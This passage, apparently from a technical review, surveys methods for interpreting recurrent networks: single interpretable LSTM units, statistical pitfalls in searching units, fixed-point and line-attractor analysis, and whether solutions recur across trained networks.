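Torre and colleagues examined the two-state network's weights and identified two groups of three "kick neurons", one group for each direction of travel. Units within a group excite each other and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, made up of about 70 units, accumulate noise, and each excites one group of kick neurons while inhibiting the other. When enough noise builds up, the input to a kick neuron rises above zero, its ReLU begins to pass a signal, and the network switches.

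Interventions supported this account. The network ran for 60 steps from the same starting points and with the same noise, with and without each change. Silencing the kick neurons or removing the noise input to the population that drives them trapped the hidden state in its current cluster. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. The same manipulations on units outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact, so the effect depended on which units were changed.

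The researchers did not predict the loop in advance, and their evidence comes from these interventions and from the course of training. Early in training, the network had only one fixed point. The loop appeared after a brief unstable period, at the same time as a second drop in the loss, so it was not built into the initial architecture. A memory of recent symbols can't explain the loop either, because the network never received symbols as input. The hidden state does retain recent noise, but gradually accumulating noise would not by itself produce fast switches that are insensitive to new noise. The researchers kept only the runs that converged, so the results don't show how often training produces this solution.

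The evidence that the two-state network reproduces the timing of its HMM is weaker. The HMM has a 5% chance of switching states at each step, however long the current stay has lasted, so about 5% of stays last a single step and 36% last more than 20. Torre and colleagues describe the network's switching as quasi-periodic, which suggests that its stays are more regular in length. Three of their four performance measures use only symbol frequencies or changes between neighbouring symbols, and would miss this difference. They found a close match on the fourth, which compares whole sequences, but a histogram of the lengths of stays would test the timing directly.

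## Single interpretable units in LSTMs trained on text

Ordinary text has no known minimal automaton, and nobody can calculate the belief states of the process that generates it. Researchers therefore can't derive in advance what the hidden state of a network trained on text should contain. Many have instead examined individual units, looking for one whose value tracks a feature of the text that a reader would recognize.

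### Cells for quotations, brackets and line length

The best-known examples come from Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and Elman networks to predict the next character in two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). The networks had one, two or three layers, with each higher layer taking the hidden states of the layer below as input. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 units and between about 50,000 and 1.3 million parameters, and they sized the other networks to match these parameter counts.

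"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" (Karpathy et al., 2015) shows passages of text with each character coloured by the value of a single cell, meaning one entry of the cell state. In the best LSTMs, one cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next line break. Another turned on inside quotation marks and stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Other cells responded to the parentheses after an "if", to strings and comments, or to the depth of indentation.

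The quotation cell tracked the long quotation even though training carried errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalize. They did not test an untrained network as a control, but their initial weights partly make up for that. All parameters started between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts the forget gates near 0.5. At that value a cell loses more than 99% of its content within seven characters, so the long memory of the slow line-length cell and the quotation cell must come from training.

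The researchers also recorded how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and the researchers described their cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell discarded its past at every step. Gates in the first layer rarely came near either extreme, which the researchers could not explain. The 0.9 threshold is a loose standard for long memory, because a cell needs a forget value of about 0.997 to keep half of its content for 230 characters without new input.

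The paper gives no count of interpretable cells. Karpathy informally estimated elsewhere that about 5% were interpretable, but he didn't publish a list of them or a criterion for including them. The paper also doesn't describe a search procedure, so readers can't tell how many cells the researchers looked at before choosing their examples.

### Comparison with n-gram models

An n-gram model predicts the next character from the last n characters, using counts from the training text. Karpathy and colleagues compared n-gram models with their networks to see whether the networks used longer context. The scores below are average log-losses, so lower is better, and they are not normalised for alphabet size.

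| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, last 3 characters | 1.521 | 1.440 |
| n-gram, last 4 characters | 1.314 | 1.213 |
| n-gram, last 20 characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| One-layer LSTM, 64 units | 1.449 | 1.355 |
| One-layer LSTM, 256 units | 1.189 | 1.026 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |

The best LSTMs performed better than the 20-character model on both texts, but the 64-unit LSTM performed worse than a model that uses only four characters. Long-range cells like those in the displays may therefore be much rarer in small networks, which have not fully learned the local patterns.

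The closing brace in the kernel code gives a more specific test, because the matching opening brace can be hundreds of characters earlier. The LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-character model when the braces were within 20 characters of each other. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. In the 2016 workshop version of the paper, Karpathy and colleagues show that the LSTM's advantage on the kernel code was largest for characters including braces, brackets, tabs and spaces, while the 20-character model did better on some capital letters and digits.

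These results are good evidence that the networks carry information for more than 20 characters. They don't show that the displayed cells carry it, because the researchers did not remove a cell and check whether the related predictions got worse. Larger networks improved mostly on local patterns. The best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors than the best of the smallest LSTMs, where an error is any character given a probability below 0.5. About 81% of that difference came from errors that a model using at most the last nine characters could have avoided.

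### How many units match by chance

Searching hundreds of units for interpretable examples can turn up matches by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 500 units against one feature, such as being inside a quotation, and none of the units is related to it. If each test has a 1% chance of a false match, about 5 units will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.3%. An analyst who tries 20 such features should expect about 100 false matches.

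The number rises further if the test treats every character as an independent sample. A slowly changing cell has almost the same value at neighbouring characters, and so does a feature like being inside a quotation. Let a be the correlation between a unit's value and its own value one character earlier, and let b be the same correlation for the feature. If these correlations fall off geometrically with distance, n characters carry about as much evidence about a link between the two as this many independent samples:

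```
effective sample size = n · (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)
```

For 500 unrelated units, 10,000 characters and a test that ignores the problem, the formula gives:

| a and b | Effective sample size | Units that pass at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 23 |
| 0.9 | about 1,050 | about 200 |
| 0.98 | about 200 | about 360 |

The last row is realistic for dialogue. If quotations average 75 characters and the gaps between them average 150, and each has a constant chance of ending at any character, b is 0.98. An unrelated cell that changes equally slowly would pass the naive test about 71% of the time.

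In a sound search, the analyst defines a feature before looking at any units. The analyst scores all 500 units against the feature's labels, then shifts the labels along the text by a random distance of thousands of characters and scores the units again. The shift breaks any real link between the labels and the units' activations but preserves how slowly each changes. Repeating this 1,000 times and recording the best score each time shows how high the best of 500 unrelated units tends to score by chance. A unit passes at the 1% level if its score on the original labels beats 99% of those best scores. If the samples were independent, lowering the threshold for each unit from 1% to 0.002% would also correct for testing 500 units.

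The selected unit then has to match the feature on held-out text. The ordinary threshold is enough for this test because only one unit is being tested. The analyst should also run the whole search on an untrained control, because a match can be statistically real without being learned. For example, a unit in Variengien and Hinaut's untrained reservoir responded selectively to "and".

In a 16-unit network, the expected number of false matches for one feature is only 0.16 if the samples are independent. Slowly changing values remain a problem in networks of any size.

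### Tools for browsing activations

Software for exploring hidden states makes it easier to find candidate units, including false ones. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool in which the user selects a phrase and a threshold. The tool finds every unit that stays above the threshold throughout the phrase, and the user can also require the units to be below it just before and after. The tool then searches the rest of the text for passages where many of the same units are on, and lists the 50 best matches.

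Such a selection can include several units by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose each of 650 units is above the threshold 30% of the time, independently at each word. About 18 of them will be above it throughout any given three-word phrase, and about 9 of those will also be below it immediately before and after the phrase. The list of matching passages helps with this problem because units selected by chance should not repeatedly match passages of the same kind.

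When Strobelt and colleagues used their tool on a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, selecting a noun phrase returned almost entirely other noun phrases. They then checked this outside the tool by recording which units were on during each noun or verb phrase in an annotated data set, and PCA on these records separated the two kinds of phrase. They say the tool can only suggest hypotheses, not confirm or deny them. They also found that single interpretable units were rare in networks trained on text, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. Single units were more often meaningful in a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, which have a more regular structure.

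Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a tool that measures how much each unit changes, on average, when a given word arrives. They concluded that information about words is highly distributed, since each word changes almost every unit and one unit may respond strongly to many words. This is partly due to the architecture, in which each word generally has a nonzero weight to every unit. Like Variengien and Hinaut's measurements, this one captures only the change at a word, so it can't identify a quotation cell that holds its value afterwards. Neither tool's developers counted interpretable units against a fixed criterion.

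### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described a sentiment unit and measured its accuracy. They trained a single-layer multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. In a multiplicative LSTM, the current input also rescales the signals from the previous hidden state. They did not use labels for whether a review was positive or negative in training the network.

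Radford and colleagues then froze the network, recorded its cell state at the end of each text, and trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty to predict sentiment from it. One unit's contribution stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the test set correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

Choosing the best of many units can't explain a result like this. The standard IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, so the accuracy of a unit unrelated to sentiment would typically differ from 50% by about 0.3 percentage points. Searching 4,096 such units would add perhaps another point. Each review also counts as one sample, so slowly changing values within a text aren't a problem.

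The researchers also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, and the reviews became positive or negative to match. This is causal evidence that the unit influences the output, although the paper shows sample reviews and doesn't measure how often setting the unit produced the intended sentiment. Some of the "negative" samples still contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

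The other 4,095 units could hold a second copy of the sentiment unit's information, and a classifier that used both copies might gain very little. So the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% doesn't show that the unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment, although Radford and colleagues interpreted it that way. Training the classifier without the sentiment unit would test for a second copy.

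### Two units for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test for a different feature, grammatical number, which they chose in advance. They used an existing LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy" even though the plural "cars" is closer. The network gets a sentence right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

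The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests, with 600 constructed sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Only two units had an exceptional effect. The table shows some of the conditions in which accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points.

| Example or type of sentence | Accuracy of full network | Unit removed | Accuracy after removal |
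|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 988 | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 776 | 63.7% |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 776 | 75.3% |

Removing unit 988 caused drops of this size only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 only when it was plural. With 600 sentences, chance variation near 50% is about 2 points, so falls of 33 to 44 points are far too large to be chance results from testing 1,300 units. An untrained control matters less here, because an untrained network could not make the verb agree with the subject across the second noun, so ablation would have nothing to remove. Lakretz and colleagues report replicating the key findings in networks with other random starts and training settings.

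When the subject has the grammatical number a unit tracks, the unit's input gate opens and its forget gate clears the old content. The input gate then largely closes and the forget gate stays near 1, which protects the stored number from the second noun. Each unit's weights to singular and plural verb forms are clearly separated, in the direction that favours the correct form.

Ablating a single unit never caused a comparable fall in accuracy on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network when the subject appeared. It worked for the next few words but gave the opposite answer around the second noun, because the other units encoded the number of the latest noun. Ten of these short-range units had weights to verb forms similar to those of units 776 and 988. Removing all ten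 reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did, based on 1,000 such removals. The network thus used a localized code for number over long distances and a distributed code over short ones.

To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that predict how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. The activation of one of these, unit 1150, rises between the subject and its verb and then drops sharply, even when the sentence contains another clause. Unit 1150 has very large positive weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988, and very large negative weights to their input gates. While it is active, both units therefore tend to keep their stored values and block input from new nouns.

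The causal evidence for these syntax units is weaker than for the number units. Removing them as a group hurt agreement more than removing random groups, with p-values of 0.024, 0.011, 0.034, 0.052 and less than 0.001 on five tests. Only the last is below 0.01, the 5% threshold divided by the number of tests. Units 776 and 988 were also the only ones whose individual removal consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to near chance. Removing unit 1150 alone did less damage, which suggests that other units help control the gates.

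### Whether single units have a special status

There is a general argument against looking for meaning in single units. If an Elman network had no squashing function φ, we could rotate its hidden states in any way and adjust the weights to keep the outputs exactly the same, but the units would have different values. Each unit would therefore be an arbitrary axis. Real networks apply φ to each unit separately, so most rotations no longer give an equivalent network of the same kind. But the recurrent weights and the readout can still combine units in any proportions, so a variable spread over 100 units can be as useful to the network as one stored in a single unit.

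An LSTM's gates weaken this argument because they multiply the cell state entry by entry. Suppose a network stores two variables, a and b, spread over two cells:

```
before the forget gates:   c1 = a + b            c2 = a − b
after the forget gates:    c1 = f1 · (a + b)     c2 = f2 · (a − b)
```

Suppose two LSTM cells each store a mixture of two features, a and b. The forget gates can't erase a and keep b, because removing a from both cells requires setting the forget values f1 and f2 to 0, which also erases b. If a is in one cell and b is in the other, the gates can erase a and leave b untouched. The network could also correct the mixtures by writing new values through the input gates, but this requires a more complicated mechanism. Radford and colleagues suggested that elementwise gates may encourage features to align with single units, but they didn't test the idea.

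The gates favour separate storage only for variables that the network must keep or erase at different times. A variable can still be spread over a group of cells whose gates open and close together, because multiplying all their values by the same number has the same effect on the variable whichever direction in the group encodes it. The grammatical-number results fit this account well. The long-range information about the subject's number, which must be kept while other units take on the number of the next noun, is concentrated in two cells. The short-range code, which every new noun can overwrite, is spread over many units.

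To test directly whether an LSTM's units are special, one could rotate the cell states at random and run the same search on the new axes. If the best rotated axes matched features as well as the best units did, the units would have no special status. This seems unlikely for the sentiment unit. If the best direction for predicting sentiment were unrelated to the 4,096 units, even the closest unit would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with it.

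Small networks may differ, because all these LSTMs are much larger than ARC's two-unit network with 10 parameters. The recurrent layers of the grammatical-number network have about 6.8 million parameters, and the sentiment network has about 82 million in total. A large network has enough units to dedicate one to a single feature, while a two-unit network may have to use both units together to represent a feature. In the hand-built parity network, for example, no threshold on either unit alone separates odd from even, so a search through single units would miss the one variable the network computes.

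## Trajectories, fixed points and whether they recur across networks

Even if no single unit represents a variable, it may still be visible in how the whole hidden state moves. Analysts usually start with the fixed points, where the state stops moving, and the points where it almost stops. Researchers could find the fixed points of the two-unit counting networks on a plot, but with 100 units they need a search algorithm.

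### Finding fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem. Let F(h, x) be the hidden state that follows h when the input is x. For a constant input x*, often zero, the quantity to minimise is half the squared distance between a hidden state and its successor:

```
q(h) = ½ | F(h, x*) − h |²
```

The procedure has four steps:

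1. Run the trained network on its task and pick several hundred of the hidden states it visits.
2. From each one, adjust the hidden state to lower q, leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep the end points where q is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is small but not zero as slow points.
4. Study how the network behaves close to each point.

Sussillo and Barak worked with continuous-time networks, where the velocity replaces F(h, x*) − h, but they note that the method applies equally well to discrete-time networks.

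Running the network until it settles would find only attractors, the fixed points that nearby states move towards. It would miss saddles, which attract states from most directions and repel them along one or a few others. Slow points matter because a network that has to remember something for only 50 steps can store it in a state that changes slowly, even if the memory eventually fades.

One of Sussillo and Barak's test tasks was the 3-bit flip-flop. The network has three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally pulse to +1 or −1, and three outputs, each of which must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. There are eight combinations to remember. The search started from 600 states of a 1,000-unit network and found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just beside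 them went to the attractors. The other two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the network uses a saddle when it switches, Sussillo and Barak varied the height of a pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle and finally crossed to the other memory's attractor.

A list of fixed points can mislead an analyst who ignores where the trajectories go. When the input is 0, the hand-built parity network leaves every hidden state (a, 0) with a between 0 and 1 unchanged. A wide enough search would therefore find a continuous line of fixed points, which could suggest that the network stores a graded quantity. On its task, the network uses only the two ends of that line, one for "even" and one for "odd".

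### Reading memory times from eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point h*, a straight-line approximation describes the network well. If δ is a small displacement from h*, then:

```
F(h* + δ, x*)  ≈  h* + J δ

along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ:
    displacement after k steps  ≈  λ^k · δ
    time constant               τ = 1 / | ln |λ| |
```

J is the Jacobian, a d × d matrix that gives the change in each unit's next value for a small change in each unit's present value. For an LSTM, h must also include the cell state. The time constant τ is the number of steps after which about 37% of the displacement is left.

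For an eigenvalue of 0.99, ln 0.99 is −0.01005, so τ is 99.5. The network has a memory of about 100 steps in that direction. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in steps | Displacement left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |

An eigenvalue with magnitude above 1 means the displacement grows, and a pair of complex eigenvalues means it rotates. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies and found a fixed point in the middle of each loop. The rotation speed predicted by the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency, even though the trajectories stayed far from the fixed points.

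The time constant measures how long a displacement near one fixed point lasts, which can differ from how long the network can use the information. In the two-unit counting network, the contraction factor of 0.775 gives a time constant of about 4 steps, yet many such networks kept count of 12 or 13 a's.

The approximation also gets worse farther from the points where the analyst made it. Sussillo and Barak tested this with a 100-unit network that reported the average of the last two input pulses and stored the two values on a sheet of slow points. They replaced the network with a set of linear rules, always using the rule of the nearest slow point, and compared their response to a new pulse with the original network's. The linear rules were much better at storing the new value than at moving the previous value into the older slot, with mean squared errors of 0.0067 and 0.074. If the pulses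 were spread evenly between −1 and 1, their variance would be 0.33, so the errors would be about 2% and 22% of it.

### A line of fixed points for sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that read real text. They trained Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks (a simpler gated design) to label reviews as positive or negative. The data were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. These networks learned from sentiment labels, unlike the network in which Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit.

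In the main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variance in hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. An untrained LSTM's hidden states on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions. As the trained network processed a review, positive words moved its hidden state from the centre of the principal-component plot towards one end, and negative words moved it towards the other.

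The search found about 500 near-fixed points, where a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001 per step. They lay along a curve that pointed in the same direction as the readout weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret this as an approximate line attractor, a line of fixed points that draws in nearby states but hardly moves them along its length. A network can use the hidden state's position on such a line as a running total that informative words change and neutral words do not.

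The linear approximation makes this precise. For a word x that is followed by k more words, the contribution along the slowest direction is approximately:

```
λ^k · ( ℓ · J_in x ) · r
```

Here J_in x is the word's immediate effect on the hidden state, ℓ measures how much of that effect goes into the slowest direction, and r is that direction. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. Yelp reviews average about 175 words, so, by the table above, the slowest direction keeps about 84% of the first word's effect until the end of the review, and the next two keep about 17%. The quantity ℓ · J_in x was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words. The direction r matched the direction of the line far better than random directions did.

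Some of this agreement was inevitable. The readout is a weighted sum, so any network that learns the task must have hidden states that separate positive from negative reviews along the readout weights. The long time constants and the word effects are more informative, because a network could have solved the task with a different kind of memory.

The comparison with untrained networks covers only the number of dimensions, but contraction theory limits the fixed points that some untrained networks can have. A contracting network has exactly one fixed point for each constant input and moves towards it quickly unless C is close to 1. An Elman network with small initial weights therefore can't have a long line of near-fixed points before training. An LSTM whose forget gates start near 1 could have slow points in many places, so for gated networks the analyst should also run the fixed-point search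 on the initial weights.

### How well the linear account predicts the output

At each step, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next hidden state with the one predicted by the linear rule of the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% of the length of the hidden state vector. The right baseline is the error from predicting that the hidden state doesn't change at all, which might also be small if the state moves slowly.

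Over many steps, the linearised network's errors built up and its trajectories diverged from the LSTM's. It was much less accurate than the LSTM at classifying whole reviews, although a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse. Adding up evidence linearly is therefore enough to do most of the task, but the linearised version of this LSTM is not an adequate replacement for it.

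A comparison with a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores word order, shows how far simple counting goes:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Elman network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

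On IMDB, all four recurrent networks did worse than the word counter, so their accuracy gives no reason to look for a mechanism beyond counting. On Yelp, the gated networks did about 2 points better than the word counter, and the line attractor doesn't explain that gain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that an unknown mechanism may handle phrases such as "not bad", where one word reverses the meaning of another.

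Nearly all combinations of architecture and data set produced the same basic mechanism, a line attractor. One exception was an Elman network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. The analysis used the networks that performed best on validation data, so it shows that different architectures can arrive at a line attractor but not how often an ordinary training run does.

### A rotating code in a seven-unit LSTM

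A line attractor keeps a stored representation constant, but some memory tasks seem to favour a code that changes. Wan, Menendez and Postle studied one such task, the 2-back, in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory* (2022), using an LSTM with only 7 hidden units. The network receives a series of items, each one of six types, and reports whether each item matches the one two places earlier. Two blank steps follow each item.

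Suppose the network has just seen item 3 and will next see item 5. When the 5 arrives, the network must compare it with the item before the 3, so it has to keep the 3 in memory but ignore it for that decision. It will need the 3 for the decision after that.

In a PCA plot of one network, which kept about 88% of the variance, the directions separating the six item types rotated steadily over time. When the next item arrived, the stored item's code was at right angles to the direction separating "match" from "non-match". The code lined up with that direction one item later, when the stored item was needed. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rotation keeps the stored item from interfering with the intervening decision.

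Ordinary PCA takes no account of which variable causes the variance, so they repeated the analysis with demixed PCA, which looks for directions that separate the average hidden states for different item types. They then fitted a single number k that best converts the early code into the code at a later step:

```
minimise over k:   Σ over items s  | z_s(t) − k · z_s(early) |²
```

Here z_s(t) is the average position for item s at step t. A k of 1 means the code is unchanged, 0 means it has vanished from the chosen plane, and a negative value means it has reversed. In the plane that best separated items about to be compared, k passed through zero just before the next item arrived and then became negative, meaning the order of the six items along the main direction had flipped.

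The task explains part of this result. If the network stored both items in the same code and added them together, it couldn't distinguish a 3 followed by a 5 from a 5 followed by a 3, so the newer and older codes must differ somewhat. Repeatedly multiplying by random recurrent weights will also rotate a code, so an untrained LSTM would be a useful comparison. The timing is a more specific finding, since the code leaves the decision direction when the item is irrelevant and returns when it matters.

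Wan and colleagues trained twelve 7-unit networks from different initial weights, discarded two that scored below 99.5%, and got consistent results from the other ten. But they had chosen 7 units because it was the smallest size at which the PCA plots looked much the same from run to run. The agreement is therefore partly a result of how they chose the size, and smaller networks evidently agreed less. They later found the same kind of reversal in ten 60-unit networks trained on oriented stimuli, which is better evidence that it recurs across networks.

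### Fixed points across architectures

The largest early study of whether such structure recurs is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined the same four architectures with two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, producing sine waves at a requested frequency, and context-dependent integration, in which a cue determines which of two noisy inputs the network should add up.

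One comparison measured geometry, the shape of the cloud of hidden states. It used SVCCA, which keeps the main principal components of each network's hidden states and finds the linear combinations of them that correlate most strongly between two networks. The other comparison measured topology, here the pattern of connections between fixed points. For the flip-flop task, the researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. This produced a graph whose nodes are fixed points and whose arrows are labeled with the probabilities of moving between them.

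The geometry differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions, but the graphs were very similar. A typical flip-flop network had eight attractors with saddles between them, whether it was an LSTM or an Elman network. In the sine-wave task, each frequency had a single fixed point with one pair of unstable, rotating directions.

The networks were less similar on context-dependent integration. All architectures had an approximate line attractor, but its topology varied with the activation function. Elman networks stored the running total in a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks had many such directions. Forget gates near 1 would probably produce extra slow directions even if the task doesn't need them.

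The method could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the researchers kept those with the most common number and discarded the rest, which were fewer than 10% of the population. The similarity of the graphs was therefore shown only for the remaining 90% or more, and the discarded networks were the ones most likely to have found a different solution.

The study also included untrained Elman networks on the integration task. Under SVCCA, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other, on average, than to tanh networks. A high similarity score can therefore reflect a shared activation function even when one of the two networks can't do the task.

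### Measuring solution degeneracy

Later work has found more variation between networks that do equally well. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this solution degeneracy. Huang and Rajan (2026), in an article of the same title, describe how they measured it in 3,400 Elman networks with tanh units, trained on the flip-flop, sine-wave generation, a delayed comparison of two values, and keeping track of a position from movement signals. They trained each network to the same low error and compared groups of 50 at three levels:

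- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' responses vary on sequences twice as long as those in training.
- **Dynamics:** how differently the hidden states move, according to Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA). This method fits a linear rule to each network's trajectories and compares the rules after the best rotation.
- **Weights:** how far apart the recurrent weight matrices are once the units have been reordered to match as closely as possible. Without the reordering, two identical networks with differently numbered units would look different.

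They then changed one factor at a time:

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | lower | higher | lower |
| Stronger feature learning | lower | higher | higher |
| More units | lower | lower | lower |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | lower | lower | lower |

Feature learning means training substantially reshapes the hidden states. The alternative, lazy learning, relies mostly on features the random initial weights already provide, so each network keeps more of its own starting pattern. Larger networks tend to learn lazily, which could have hidden the effect of size, so Huang and Rajan held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied the number of units.

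Huang and Rajan made tasks harder by adding independent inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or adding a second objective. Networks trained on harder tasks had fewer kinds of dynamics, but their weights differed more from one network to another. Huang and Rajan suggest that good solutions to harder tasks are more scattered in weight space, partly because the weights have to move further from their random starting values.

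The most relevant finding for small networks is that those with fewer units varied more at every level, so an analyst who explains one small network has less reason to expect the next to work the same way. This fits with Wan and colleagues, who needed at least 7 units to get consistent solutions. With stronger feature learning, networks had more similar dynamics but responded less alike on longer sequences, so similar dynamics don't guarantee similar behaviour.

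Other studies have found distinct types of solution within one task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks whose settings differed only by chance and sorted them into a handful of classes by their simplified dynamics. Neural activity on the training inputs partly predicted the class, although the networks' outputs on those inputs were the same. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks learned to switch between slow and fast rhythms. Several internal structures solved the task, but the group of units behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs. Some features of a mechanism can therefore recur while others vary, so an analyst who claims recurrence needs to say which feature recurs.

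### Solutions that ordinary training seldom finds

Even a solution that every training run finds may not be the only one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for others by penalising similarity to the usual one. They first trained a reference network, then trained a second network on the same task with an extra term in the loss:

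```
loss = task error + λ · S( second network, reference network )
```

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and S is the share of the variance in the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the second network's activity. Both networks must produce nearly the same outputs, so Qian and Pehlevan removed the part of the activity that affects the readout before computing S. They could then repeat the process by training a third network to differ from the first two.

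The penalty depends on which network is used to predict the other. The second network could copy the reference solution in a small group of units and fill the rest with unrelated activity. The reference network would then predict little of the second network's total variance, so a penalty on that prediction would be low even though the second network still solved the task the same way. A penalty on predicting the reference network from the second network would be high, because the copied units would predict it perfectly.

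The comparison used 40 standard networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On context-dependent integration, all 40 developed the familiar pair of line attractors. On the flip-flop, the activity of each standard network almost perfectly predicted that of the others, and the reference network had the expected cube of eight attractors. The third task, remembering an angle, produced a ring of near-fixed points.

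The penalised networks solved these tasks with oscillations. In the flip-flop, one had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. A second had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none attracted nearby states. In the angle task, the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay. On the integration task, a linear probe could read from the standard networks which of the two inputs was relevant, but the first penalised network required a nonlinear probe to reach similar accuracy. An analyst who looked only for attractors or linear codes would have missed much of how these networks worked.

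The alternative solutions perform differently from the usual one, which confirms that they are not just rotated copies of it. Standard networks were typically better under the conditions used in training, and the penalised flip-flop networks made small but visible output errors. On the angle task, the first penalised network did significantly better than the standard ones when both the noise and the memory delay were large, and significantly worse when the delay was short. The second never did better than the standard ones, and Qian and Pehlevan suggest that it simply hadn't learned the task as well. All three tasks normally lead to attractors, so the results may not extend to tasks, such as timing, where standard networks already vary.

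*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) found different solutions without retraining from scratch. It started from a 64-unit flip-flop network with fixed points at the corners of a cube and changed the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Undirected walks along these directions led to networks whose dynamics differed from the original's about as much as those of independently trained networks did. Walks steered towards different dynamics produced larger differences with smaller changes to the weights. Networks with very different mechanisms can therefore have similar weights, so similar weights are poor evidence that two networks work in the same way.

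These findings are compatible with the shared fixed points of the 2019 comparison, because the 2019 networks came from ordinary training and the alternatives came from procedures designed to avoid its usual results. A network can therefore solve the flip-flop task without eight attractors, although gradient descent from random weights tends to produce them.

### What agreement between networks can establish

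Agreement across random seeds shows that a training procedure regularly produces a structure, and testing more networks makes this evidence stronger. If all of 10 independently trained networks have the structure, the procedure could still fail to produce it in up to 26% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. If all of 40 have it, the limit is about 7%. These limits apply only if nobody selected the networks for agreement, and only to the architecture, data, initial weights and training settings used.

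Agreement across networks doesn't by itself show that training produced the structure. In contracting networks, for example, hidden states would cluster by recent input in all 40 seeds even without training. Repeating the analysis on 40 untrained networks would reveal this, but training 400 more would not. Using several architectures helps rule out causes specific to one, such as gates, but all these networks still share a recurrent update and a linear readout.

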